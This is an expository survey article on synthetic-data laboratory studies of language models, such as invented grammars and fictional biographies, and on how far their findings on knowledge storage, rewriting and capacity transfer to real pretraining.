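# Synthetic-Task Laboratories for Language Models, and Whether Their Findings Hold in Real Training

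## What a synthetic-task laboratory is and what would count as transfer

A synthetic-task laboratory is a study that trains or fine-tunes language models on text generated by a program, so that the researchers know every fact, rule and reasoning step in the data. The models are small by current standards, often around a hundred million parameters, and the texts include strings of digits that obey an invented grammar, biographies of fictional people, and puzzles built on random graphs. Researchers use these studies to work out how a model stores facts, how it learns to reason in steps, and what later training changes inside it. It is harder to establish whether the answers also hold for models with billions of parameters trained on ordinary text.

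Transfer matters to safety researchers because, if training on a given kind of data reliably produces a known internal structure, a developer could use a model's training to argue about what the model can do. For example, the developer could argue that fine-tuning has only put a thin "wrapper" over an ability the model still has.

### Training a language model

A language model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are short words, fragments of longer ones, digits and punctuation marks. Most current models are transformers, networks that pass the text through a stack of similar layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, which is a vector of numbers (768 in the small GPT-2 design that many laboratory studies use). An operation called attention lets each token's vector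 draw on the vectors of earlier tokens.

Training adjusts the parameters θ to lower a single number, the loss. For a text of tokens x₁, …, x_T it is

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

the average surprise at each token given the ones before it. A model that gives the true next token a probability of one half pays log 2, about 0.69, for it; a model that gives it a probability of one in a thousand pays 6.9. (Perplexity, which many papers report instead, is e raised to the loss.) The training program computes the loss on a batch of text, works out how a tiny change in each parameter would alter it, nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. The formula has no term for facts, grammar or deduction. A model acquires them only so far as they help to predict the next token.

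Developers now train language models in three stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents an unusually open example, the Allen Institute for AI's models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Pretraining is next-token prediction on a broad corpus, here up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from the web. Mid-training uses the same loss on narrower data, here 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked responses, and usually ends with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The later stages use far less data. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists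 about 2.3 million reasoning traces for supervised fine-tuning, 200,000 pairs of better and worse answers for an intermediate step, and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

University groups rarely have the computing power for any of this. They tend to work at academic scale, pretraining models of about 1.3 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens of real text.

### Why web text hides cause and effect

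A model that correctly answers "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?" may have extracted the answer from a biography, or it may have memorized the answer after seeing the same question in training. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.1, point out that deleting the question from the corpus and retraining would not show which happened, because the corpus might still contain a question about where Lincoln grew up, or the same question in French or broken English.

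Outside researchers usually can't inspect a model's training data. Ettinger and colleagues note that the leading open experiments on reinforcement learning build on models whose pretraining and mid-training data are undisclosed. If the test questions leaked into mid-training, a meaningless reward can appear to work as well as a true one, and the experimenter credits reinforcement learning with something the model had already memorized. Publishing the corpus, as the Olmo team does, helps only in part, because a researcher can search six trillion tokens for a question but can hardly search for every sentence from which the model could have learned the same thing.

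Web text also trains every skill at once, and the loss averages over them all. *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1 (Allen-Zhu, 2025) gives the example of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. Models of its family often reach a lower perplexity early in training because they memorize quickly, but then do badly at complex reasoning. Choosing an architecture by its loss can therefore favor one that is worse at reasoning.

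Results also depend on chance, because each run starts from random parameter values and reads the data in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. At academic scale, Allen-Zhu found that changing only the seed can move benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 points. The variation reached 4 points on LAMBADA, which tests guessing a passage's last word, 3 on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, and 9 and 8 on FDA and SWDE, which test extracting information from documents. A two-point gain under these conditions is therefore not evidence that a new data recipe is better. Allen-Zhu is arguing for his own alternative, but the Olmo team, which had no alternative to promote, had the same problem. Its small development models scored at random on some tasks and differed by less than the noise on others, so the team averaged over clusters of tasks and dropped the noisiest. The standard remedy is to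 repeat every run with several seeds, but as *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) notes, the cost of pretraining severely limits such experiments.

### The laboratory method, step by step

Writing the data oneself avoids these problems. The method has five steps, and Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) carried out all of them with an invented language in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 1.

Their generator is a context-free grammar, a set of replacement rules such as "20 becomes 16 17" or "7 becomes 2 2 1". The program starts from a root symbol, replaces it with two or three others, and then replaces each of those in the same way. After six rounds it has a string of up to 3⁶ = 729 digits, each of them a 1, 2 or 3. They chose grammars because claiming that a network has found an algorithm makes sense only if there is a known algorithm to compare it with. For grammars, that algorithm is dynamic programming,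 which works out which symbols could have produced each short stretch of the string and joins short stretches into longer ones. Their grammars are also locally ambiguous because the same few digits can come from several different rules, so parsing requires considering the whole string. The hardest grammar probably has more than 10⁸⁰ valid strings, which is too many to memorize, but they are such a tiny fraction of all strings of that length that a model couldn't produce one by chance.

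Next they trained models of GPT-2's size from scratch to predict the next digit in generated strings. The training data included no rules or parses.

The third step is to vary one property of the data while holding the rest fixed. Allen-Zhu and Li varied how clean the training strings were. Models trained only on grammatical strings performed badly when given a corrupted opening, for example one with 15% of its symbols flipped at random. Models whose training data contained a 10% perturbation performed much better. Since the generator changed nothing else, the difference can be attributed to the perturbation, which is almost never possible with web data.

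To test the model, the researchers drew new strings from the grammar, showed it the first 50 digits of each and found that its completions obeyed the rules most of the time. They also measured the entropy of its output to check that it was not reciting a small memorized subset. On the hardest grammar, the entropy was between 269 and 275 bits, depending on the architecture variant, against 268 for the true language.

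Finally, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to inspect the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to test what information they hold (reviewed in Belinkov 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). The researcher freezes the trained model, runs text through it, and collects each hidden state h with a label y that the generator supplies. The probe is typically as simple as p(y | h) = softmax(Wh + b), where only the matrix W and the vector b are learned, and the researcher measures its accuracy on fresh text. Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether a linear probe could identify, from the hidden states, which hidden grammar symbols each digit descended from. It did so almost perfectly, even though those symbols never appeared in the model's training data.

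*On the data requirements of probing* (2022) warns that a large probe may learn the task itself, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe and not the model. Researchers therefore keep probes linear or nearly linear. A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use. Testing whether the model uses it requires changing the activations and observing the output.

The same method solves the Lincoln problem. For Part 3.1, Allen-Zhu and Li used a program to generate 100,000 fictional people with six attributes each. They trained models on the biographies of all these people, showed them questions and answers about half of the people, and then asked about the other half. The training data contained no questions about anyone in that second half, in any wording or language.

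### From toy tasks to a "physics" of language models

Synthetic tasks are older than language models. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) traces them back to the XOR problem, a four-row logic table that motivated early work on neural networks. The paper's own set of twenty tasks, known as bAbI, is the usual starting point for language. A simulated world, like a text adventure game, moves characters and objects around and generates short stories with questions. One story reads "John is in the playground. John picked up the football," and the question is "Where is the football?" Each task is meant to test one skill, such as chaining two facts, counting, simple negation or finding a path. Weston and colleagues borrowed this idea from software testing, where engineers test each component separately so that a failure points to its cause. They also released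 the stories in Hindi and with the English words shuffled into nonsense. A system that learned from the data alone should do equally well on all three versions, unlike one that relied on outside knowledge of English.

The paper claims only that success on the tasks is a prerequisite for full text understanding. Passing them proves little, since their world has about 150 words, four actors and six locations, but a failure is meant to show that a model lacks an ability that full understanding requires.

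Others added harder tests of generalization. In 2018 Lake and Baroni trained networks to turn written commands into actions, then tested them on commands that combined familiar pieces in new ways. The *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) applies this design to a pretrained model fine-tuned on a few dozen arithmetic facts. In a different line of work, which *BeyondWeb* (2025) traces to the TinyStories dataset of 2023, large language models write the training text for small ones. That text is also synthetic, but it doesn't make a laboratory because nobody has a list of what it contains.

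From 2023 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, then at Meta's FAIR laboratory, and several co-authors developed the approach into a research programme called "Physics of Language Models". It covers grammar, then stored knowledge, then reasoning, and most recently architecture. *Physics of Language Models*, Part 2.1 (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which belongs to the work on reasoning, studies grade-school mathematics. In the abstract for his 2024 tutorial, *Physics of Language Models*, at the machine-learning conference ICML, Allen-Zhu promises "universal laws of all LLMs" rather than facts about one version of GPT or Llama. In Part 4.1 he compares his tasks to frictionless planes, vacuum chambers and Galileo dropping weights from the tower of Pisa.

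The comparison explains the method's appeal, and physicists have adopted the method too. In *Towards a Science of AI*, a talk at the Perimeter Institute, Barkeshli (2026) argues for synthetic data whose complexity the experimenter can tune. The comparison also shows the method's main weakness. A physicist who has solved the frictionless plane can add a known term for friction and predict motion on a real slope, but nobody has an equation that corrects results from an invented grammar to predict results on web text. Each finding therefore has to be checked separately in real training.

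### What counts as transfer

A laboratory finding has the form "changing property P of the training causes behaviour or structure S in the model". It transfers if the same change affects S in the same direction, and by enough to matter, in models trained on ordinary text at academic scale or above. The exact numbers need not match. Four kinds of evidence bear on whether a finding transfers, and they differ considerably in strength.

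The weakest evidence of transfer is resemblance, where a large model shows a behaviour that looks like the one in the laboratory. For example, the grammar models trained on partly corrupted strings developed what Allen-Zhu and Li call a "mode switch" between making mistakes and avoiding them, and they report that Llama and GPT-3 behave similarly when they complete text. This is suggestive, but a large model can develop the same behaviour for a different reason.

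Probing a large model goes further because it looks for the predicted structure inside the model. Open developers have made this easier by publishing checkpoints after each stage of post-training. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions, and such checkpoints let it follow three of them stage by stage. Finding the structure does not show what caused it.

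Researchers can test whether a property of the training data causes an effect by changing that property in a real pipeline and comparing the result with a run, or a part of the same run, that lacks the change. *Train Once, Answer All* reduces the number of runs needed by placing several independent experiments inside a single pretraining run, after testing whether they would interfere with one another. The experiments barely change the model's overall performance.

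The remaining kind of evidence is a prediction made before the large run, which protects against explanations fitted afterwards. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2, trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and compared them with earlier results from models under 100 million parameters. One of those results was that a Canon layer, a component that adds little computation, improves transformers. Because he made both the predictions and the test, replication by someone else would strengthen the evidence considerably.

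The verdicts on individual findings follow from these distinctions.

| Verdict | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | An intervention or a prior prediction, in models trained on real text at academic scale or above, came out as the laboratory finding implies, and no comparable test went the other way |
| Partly confirmed | The effect appears in real training but is weaker or holds only under some conditions, or probing of large models supports it and nobody has tested the cause |
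| Contradicted | A test able to detect the effect found nothing, or found the reverse |
| Untested | Nobody has run such a test, only resemblance supports the finding, or the test could not have detected the effect |

A comparison in real training can count against a laboratory result only if it is able to detect the difference the laboratory found. Allen-Zhu asked his academic-scale models a two-hop question, which requires chaining two facts. The text gives three people's birth years, says that three others were each born in the same year as one of them, and asks for the birth year of one of these others. Every model scored 30 to 36%, and guessing yields 33%. A comparison of two architectures on that question would show a tie, which would be no evidence against a laboratory result that separates them.

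### Threats to transfer

Model size is an obvious reason a laboratory result may not transfer. Transformers much smaller than GPT-2 small cannot learn the hardest of the invented grammars, while a network of about 100,000 parameters learns a grammar derived from real English sentences. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a fairly sharp boundary among very small models between those that can do a task at a given length and those that cannot. When a laboratory study finds that transformers fail at a task, the models tested may therefore just have been too small. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) notes that its own results may not extend to larger models.

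Giving small and large models the same task is an imperfect check of transfer. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) trained small transformers on each task from scratch but gave five pretrained large models a written description and three solved examples, so the two scores measure different things. The researchers also had to leave out one family of tasks for the large models because those tasks have hidden positions that a model can only learn in training.

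Laboratories also tend to teach one skill at a time, and a skill learned alone may take a form it would never take in a model with many skills. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) mainly studies how off-the-shelf large models handle "off-by-one" addition, where the worked examples in the prompt follow the rule that 1+1=3. In a side experiment, the researchers trained a toy transformer on a mixture of ordinary and off-by-two addition, hoping it would generalize to off-by-one. The toy model did tend to output 1+1=3, but apparently by averaging 2 and 4, which its score alone would not have revealed.

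The knowledge task in Part 4.1 also distorts how often facts are repeated. It presents each invented biography 100 times, which Allen-Zhu regards as a stand-in for rare knowledge, but many facts on the web appear far less often.

A laboratory corpus also usually has no competing text. In real pretraining, the same parameters must fit recipes, court rulings and Python, whereas in two of the Part 4.1 tasks the loss covers only the answer, not even the problem statement. The generator for those tasks also draws easy instances more often than hard ones, so that skills build up in order. Allen-Zhu defends this as a simulation of the ideal training data of the future. If so, some of his results are predictions about pipelines that do not exist yet, and a failure to see them in today's models would be hard to interpret.

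The last threat is that someone who already expects a result chooses the generator, and small choices can favour that result without any bad faith. Allen-Zhu and Li say they picked a grammar family with a "canonical representation" to get the clearest picture of the network's internals, and that they do not claim to cover all grammars. They also had every rule apply with equal probability, leaving out very rare rules because these require larger networks and longer training and make the internals harder to interpret. They report that the results hold for uneven probabilities as long as these are not heavily unbalanced. Natural language, however, is heavily unbalanced, with a few very common constructions and a very long tail of rare ones.

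## How facts must be written in the training text to be recalled later

A language model can reproduce a passage word for word and still be unable to answer a simple question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li showed this with the fictional biographies of Part 3.1 and traced the failure to how the training text presents each fact. Their remedy, knowledge augmentation, is to state the same fact in several wordings or orders. Developers have since rewritten trillions of tokens of web text for pretraining, which provides large-scale evidence to compare with this laboratory finding.

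### The biographies and the test

Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people, each with a unique name. They drew each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer independently and at random, with 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 companies to choose from. Each person works in the city where their employer has its headquarters. The biographies have six sentences, one per attribute, and each sentence is based on one of about 50 templates. For example, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied Communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. Because the draws are random, a model can't use general knowledge to guess that Anya works at Meta. Allen-Zhu and Li also had Llama write more natural biographies, and it added details such as an internship with a New York senator.

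They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model from scratch on the biographies alone, for about 540 passes through the set. After this training, it correctly predicted the first token of each attribute in the biographies more than 99% of the time. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people ("What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?") and tested it on the same questions about the other half, counting only exact answers. The fine-tuning teaches the model what a question looks like, so that the test can measure knowledge extraction, the ability to answer questions about facts the model saw only as running text.

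| What the model read in pretraining | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One biography per person, sentences always in the same order | 9.7% |
| One biography per person, sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five biographies in different wordings, same order | 41% |
| Five biographies in different wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |
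| One biography per person, plus questions about half the people | 86.6% |

The 9.7% overstates how well the model recalled most facts. More than half of it comes from birth dates, which the model got right 33% of the time because the date always came right after the name. Training lasted equally long in the first five rows, so a model with five versions of Anya's biography trained on each version about a fifth as often. The gain therefore came from variety, not extra exposure. Translation into French also raised accuracy, to about 40%.

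Model size did not explain the failure. Allen-Zhu and Li tried a model with 682 million parameters, almost 7,000 for each person, and 1,350 passes through the data, but accuracy on the other half stayed near zero. To check whether fine-tuning had overwritten what the model knew, they also used LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and learns only a small correction to them. Accuracy improved only slightly. The model had stored the text, but not in a form it could use to answer questions.

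### What the model attaches a fact to

Two kinds of probe show where the model stored the fact. Allen-Zhu and Li call the first P-probing (for position). At the word just before each of a biography's six attributes, they trained a classifier to predict all six from the model's last layer. The classifier was linear apart from a small adjustment to the input embeddings. In Anya's original biography, the first of these words is "on" in "was born on", when the model has seen her name but none of her attributes.

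If the model had learned that Anya works at Meta, a probe at that first stop could already find "Meta". With one fixed wording, the probe's accuracy for the employer stayed at 1 to 2%, no better than guessing, until the word immediately before the employer's name, where it jumped to nearly 100%. The model had in effect linked Meta to the whole preceding description (Anya Briar Forger, born on October 2, 1996, raised in Princeton, with a Communications degree from MIT) rather than to her name alone. With five shuffled wordings, the probe found the employer 99.9% of the time at the first stop.

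This is unsurprising given the loss function. By the time the model has to predict "Meta", it has read four earlier sentences, and any combination of their contents that singles Anya out will lower the loss, so training doesn't favour the name over other cues. When the sentences come in many orders, the employer sometimes follows the name directly, and the name is the only cue that is always present. Repeating the full name in every sentence was enough on its own to move the employer probe to a little over 50% well before the employer appeared.

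The second method, Q-probing (for query), feeds the model only a person's name and trains a linear classifier on the final hidden state. This input is closer to what a question provides. Q-probing accuracy closely tracked question-answering accuracy across the different ways of writing the biographies. A probe can detect information that a model never uses, so the question-answering results provide an independent check.

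A model can also learn to predict one fact from another instead of from the person's name. In a variant of the data, Allen-Zhu and Li kept the sentences in three fixed pairs, such as the university followed by the major, and shuffled only the pairs. Probes for the major became much more accurate once the university had appeared, and more variety in the text reduced this dependence but didn't remove it. A model trained to fill in masked words, as Google's BERT was, had a worse version of this problem. Because it uses the words on both sides of a gap, it learned to predict "Bellevue" from the "WA" next to it, and it failed to tie most attributes to names even with augmented data. It did well only on birth dates and majors, which are mostly single or independent words.

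Earlier probing studies, cited by Allen-Zhu and Li, found that models trained on internet text linearly encode facts at the names of people and places. That text stated the same facts in many wordings, so the result fits the laboratory account. But the studies examined models after training and did not vary the training text, so they only partly confirm the mechanism.

### Questions in pretraining, and famous people

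The last row of the table shows what Allen-Zhu and Li call mixed training, in which they put questions about half of the people into pretraining alongside everyone's biographies. The model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, although each person had only one biography. With the Llama-written biographies, the figure was 77.7%.

The model first memorized the answers to the questions, then used them to learn the biographies of the same people, and only later managed to learn the biographies of the other half and answer questions about them. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this odd order to studying to pass the test. In their main setting, questions made up 80% of the training tokens, and accuracy fell with a smaller share. They note that only 2% of Llama's training tokens came from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. So the experiment supports putting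 some questions into pretraining, but it doesn't show that a realistic share would have the same effect.

More surprisingly, rewriting some people's biographies also helped the model recall facts about people whose biographies were not rewritten. The researchers added another 100,000 people, called "celebrities", and gave each five biographies with different wordings and sentence orders. The original 100,000 people kept their single biographies, with sentences in random order. After fine-tuning on questions about celebrities only, accuracy on the original group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, and the probes showed that the model encoded the original group's attributes closer to their names. On the Llama-written biographies, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%.

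The model seems to have learned a general way of storing facts under names, and to have applied it to people whose biographies appeared in only one wording. This effect depends on format. Replacing the celebrities with ordinary text from Wikipedia and books gave no such benefit, and the gain shrank when the two groups' biographies differed in style, for example when only one group's text repeated full names. Allen-Zhu and Li take the result as a strong sign that the same thing happens in real training. That is plausible, since the web covers many famous people and far more obscure ones, but they did not test it there, and web pages about obscure people rarely share the format of pages about famous ones.

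### How recall develops, and what new facts do to old ones

Part 3.1 tests models after pretraining has finished. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked the same kind of knowledge as it appeared during training. They adapted the biographies for a 44-million-parameter transformer, generated a new biography each time so that the model never saw the same text twice, and held out some sentence templates for each person for testing. They measured the loss on the attribute words alone.

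A model that has no information about individuals can still learn which answers are common. Its best possible loss is the entropy of the attribute, H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over the possible values v. For 100 equally likely majors, H is log 100, or about 4.6. Any loss below H therefore means the model has learned something about particular people.

During training, the loss fell quickly to H, stayed there for a long time, and then dropped as the model began to learn which facts belonged to which person. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. To find out what the model was learning during the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues saved a reference model's attention patterns at different points in training and made a new model use them from the start. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. So the model spends this phase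 learning to attend to the name. Until it does, the error signal spreads over irrelevant words, and the layers that would store the fact learn little.

This partly explains the celebrity effect. When some people appeared more often than others, with frequency proportional to 1/i^α for the i-th most common person, the plateau became shorter, and an α between 0.6 and 0.8 worked best. The model learns where to look from a few frequent people, then applies that skill to everyone. But learning the rare people takes longer when the data are uneven, so a better schedule trains on a small group first and on everybody afterwards. Zucchet and colleagues point out that the effect may be larger in Allen-Zhu and Li's data because each ordinary person there has only one biography.

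Their experiments on new facts are relevant to updating models by fine-tuning. As soon as the model had learned about some people, it also gave confident wrong answers about people it had not seen in training. Fine-tuning it on biographies of new people then erased much of what it knew about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones, though it did learn them with longer fine-tuning. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data helped the model recover afterwards but did not prevent the initial loss. Fine-tuning on people it already knew did not cause this loss.

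Attention patterns stayed stable, which suggests that the facts were lost in the feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that act as a lookup table. A tiny network with no attention reproduced the main pattern. Zucchet and colleagues connect this to practitioners' experience that fine-tuning is a poor way to add knowledge. But the two are only similar, and real fine-tuning sets rarely consist entirely of new people, so on this evidence the claim is untested at scale. The next section covers how many facts a given number of parameters can hold.

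### Rewritten text in real pretraining

Allen-Zhu and Li concluded from their results that rare but important documents should be rewritten before pretraining, because waiting until fine-tuning is too late. They thought a small model could do the rewriting, since it only has to restate the text it is given. Rewriting has since become common. The data company behind *BeyondWeb* reports that its rephrased documents were part of the 7-trillion-token corpus for Arcee AI's 4.5-billion-parameter model.

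The best-documented large example of rewritten training text is Nvidia's *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024), a corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Models wrote 1.9 trillion of those tokens. Three classifiers scored every document for quality, and a 12-billion-parameter model then rewrote the low-quality documents as clean encyclopedic prose and the high-quality ones in five ways, including question-and-answer pairs, summaries and lists of facts.

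Su and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on one trillion tokens, 73% from the corpus under test and the rest from a fixed mix of code, books, papers and similar text. They scored the models on ten tests of common sense, knowledge and reasoning. The two rival corpora, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, are heavily filtered web text that has not been rewritten. The lower half of the table comes from separate runs that Su and colleagues designed to isolate the effect of rewriting.

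| Web text in an 8B model's training data | Ten-task average |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 53.2 |
| DCLM | 57.0 |
| Nemotron-CC, full corpus | 57.8 |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality subset | 60.1 |
| *Isolating the rewriting* | |
| Web text including low-quality documents | 52.5 |
| The same, with the low-quality documents rewritten | 54.0 |
| Mainly high-quality documents, repeated eight times | 55.8 |
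| The same, with four of the eight repetitions replaced by rewrites | 56.7 |

In Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu describes Nemotron-CC's rewriting as an application of knowledge augmentation and cites its leads of 3 points over DCLM and 7 over FineWeb-Edu to show how large the gap is in practice. Those leads are for Nemotron-CC's high-quality subset, which differs from those datasets in filtering, text extraction and deduplication as well as rewriting. The full corpus leads DCLM by less than a point.

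In the runs that isolated its effect, rewriting added 1.5 points for low-quality text and 0.9 for high-quality text. Selection mattered more, as moving from the low-quality blend to the high-quality one, with no rewriting in either, added 3.3 points. In other runs, Su and colleagues trained on documents that different classifiers had picked from 13 snapshots of the crawl, apparently without any rewritten text. Models trained on the documents picked by FineWeb-Edu's own classifier scored 59.0, nearly six points above the published FineWeb-Edu corpus, and those trained on the picks of Nvidia's combination of classifiers scored 59.4. The blends differ between experiments, so the numbers can't simply be subtracted, but they leave little of the 7-point lead for rewriting to explain.

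These are single runs, and a gain of 0.9 could be partly due to chance. The rewrites may also have introduced errors. Su and colleagues did not check them against the originals, and when they rewrote low-quality text, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 48.2 to 47.1. Still, nothing suggests that rewritten text does lasting harm in long runs. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens, about half of them from Nemotron-CC, averaged 64.7, compared with 64.2 for Llama 3.1 8B, which had the same amount of training.

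### Why the gain is hard to interpret

The laboratory experiment changes only the wording, but rewriting a web page with a language model also changes several other things, any of which may explain a higher benchmark score.

Rewriting a web page makes it cleaner, because the rewrite drops menus, spelling mistakes and advertising. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes rewriting into clear prose as akin to aggressive filtering, so an ablation that compares raw pages with rewritten ones does not fully separate the effect of cleaner text from the effect of new wording. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), which builds a medical text model from web pages, tries to separate them. Filtering gave more medical terms per token, rewriting put each term in more varied contexts, and the two together beat either alone. Rewriting alone was less dependable, since with a million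 source documents, text rewritten by one model did better than the raw pages and text rewritten by another did worse.

The format of the training text is another factor. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, usually half original web text and half rewritten text, and averaged scores over 12 benchmarks. The original text alone scored 11.8. Adding a plain encyclopedic paraphrase raised this to 13.1, still below the 13.8 for DCLM without any rewriting. Adding question-and-answer pairs gave 14.6, and adding mathematical word problems made from the documents gave 15.3. Repeated runs varied by less than half a point, so the ranking is mostly real, but Niklaus and colleagues warn that some of it reflects a match between the format of the training text and that of the benchmarks.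 For example, rewriting documents as tables with a question added almost 19 points on SQuAD, which tests whether a model can find an answer in a passage it is given and does not measure recall of stored facts.

A large language model that rewrites training documents can also correct or complete them from memory, which the templates in the main biography experiments cannot do. *RePro* (2025) compared a small rewriter trained to stay faithful to its source with a 30-billion-parameter model that wrote question-and-answer pairs. The question-and-answer text helped with reading and world knowledge but did worse overall, and the paper suggests that much of its gain came from the larger model's own knowledge. Niklaus and colleagues instead found question-and-answer pairs better than plain paraphrases, perhaps because they used different benchmarks and rewriters.

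Two of Niklaus and colleagues' results do fit the laboratory account. First, a rewriter with one billion parameters did as well as one with 27 billion, at least for most prompts, as Allen-Zhu and Li had expected. Second, varied output was more useful for training than tidy but repetitive output. The small model SmolLM2 often failed to finish the word problems it was supposed to write, yet its text trained better models than text from Qwen 3, which always followed the instructions but began 7,619 of 10,000 outputs the same way.

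The findings on mixed training are partly confirmed. The question-and-answer results give related support, and Allen-Zhu and Li report that a follow-up study by Jiang and co-authors confirmed their findings on the pretrained Llama-7B. But the laboratory claim was that questions about some facts make other facts easier to extract, and benchmarks that reward a familiar question format are not evidence for that.

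### New wordings against plain repetition

In 2026, several groups tested whether a model learns more from ten wordings of a text than from reading the same wording ten times, with the underlying documents held fixed. This is the closest comparison to the biography experiments. The groups ran these tests mainly because they expect to run out of good human-written text.

In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) trained models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters on only a tenth of the text that such models would normally need. One group trained on this text repeatedly until it stopped improving. The other group trained on versions written by a generator, which rephrased the documents and turned them into questions, comparisons and explanations, and was rewarded for staying faithful to the source. Rewriting yielded 3.4 to 5.2 times as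 many effective tokens as repetition, where effective tokens are the amount of fresh text that would have produced the same score. At the two larger sizes, rewriting also beat training on fresh text. Because the generator was also rewarded for text that the model had not yet absorbed, judged with the help of a collection of question-and-instruction tasks called FLAN, the format problem may affect this result too.

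*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring the loss on ordinary web text. A 300-million-parameter model had 200 million tokens to learn from, and its loss fell steadily as the number of rephrasings per document rose to 32. With 32 rephrasings, the gain was equivalent to 1.48 times as much data. This advantage is much smaller, but a benchmark's question format can't have produced it.

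All of these models are below academic scale in parameters, tokens or both. The closest test at commercial scale used an early checkpoint of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. *Work Agents* (2026) reports the result second-hand. The model scored 28.94% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard to answer from memory, after training once on each of ten different rephrasings of knowledge-rich text, compared with 23.76% after training ten times on the original text.

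A gain of five points is much smaller than the jump from 9.7% to 96.6%, probably because the web already states most well-known facts in many wordings, whereas the biographies started with no such variety. If so, rewriting should help most with obscure facts. The gain is indeed larger on SimpleQA than on MMLU, where Nvidia's swap of repetitions for rewrites added only 0.2 points, but the two experiments differ in too many other respects to settle the question. Most of the work is in English, as *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) points out, and languages with less text online might benefit more.

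The laboratory finding on knowledge augmentation therefore holds only partly in real training. Stating facts in several ways helps real models recall them, but the measured effect is much smaller than in the laboratory, and nobody has cleanly separated it from the effects of better formatting and cleaner text. A sharper test would add invented biographies to a real pretraining corpus, some in one wording and others in five, and compare how well the trained model recalls each group.

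## How many facts a model of a given size can hold

Even when the training text states every fact in many ways, a model's parameter count limits how many facts it can store. In Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li measured this limit at about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter for a transformer. From this they predicted that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks, a much bolder claim than the measurement.

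### From loss to bits

One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so choosing one of D equally likely values takes log₂ D bits. Allen-Zhu and Li count bits using the invented biographies from Part 3.1, except that the program now picks new sentence templates and a new sentence order each time a person appears.

If a model gives the true value a probability q, its loss on that value is −ln q, and it has learned log₂(D × q) bits about it. A model that guesses evenly among the D possible values (q = 1/D) has learned nothing, and each doubling of q adds one bit, up to log₂ D bits when the model is certain. The calculation uses only the loss on the words that state the value, so predicting "was born on" correctly doesn't count.

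For N people and a model with P parameters, the capacity ratio is

R = [N log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P.

Here N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes, p₁ is the average loss on a name, and p₂ is the average loss on all of a person's attributes together. Even a perfect model has a name loss of ln N, because any of the N people may come next in the text. The first term is therefore at most N log₂(N₀/N), the information about which of the possible names occur in the data.

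The numerator is a lower bound on the memory the model needs, which Allen-Zhu and Li prove by counting. Training turns a random dataset into one setting of the parameters. If the parameters can take only M different settings, they can't encode the right answers for more than M datasets. The proof extends this count to models that are right only some of the time. The bound holds on average over random datasets and not for any particular one, since a designer could build a known set of facts into the architecture.

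A birth date in this data has one of 12 months, 28 days and 200 years, so there are 67,200 possible dates, and each date carries log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16.04 bits. A model that knows the month and year but guesses the day has learned 11.23 of those bits. The other attributes are counted the same way, except that the work city adds no bits because it follows from the employer.

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
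|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| One person, without the name | | 47.6 |

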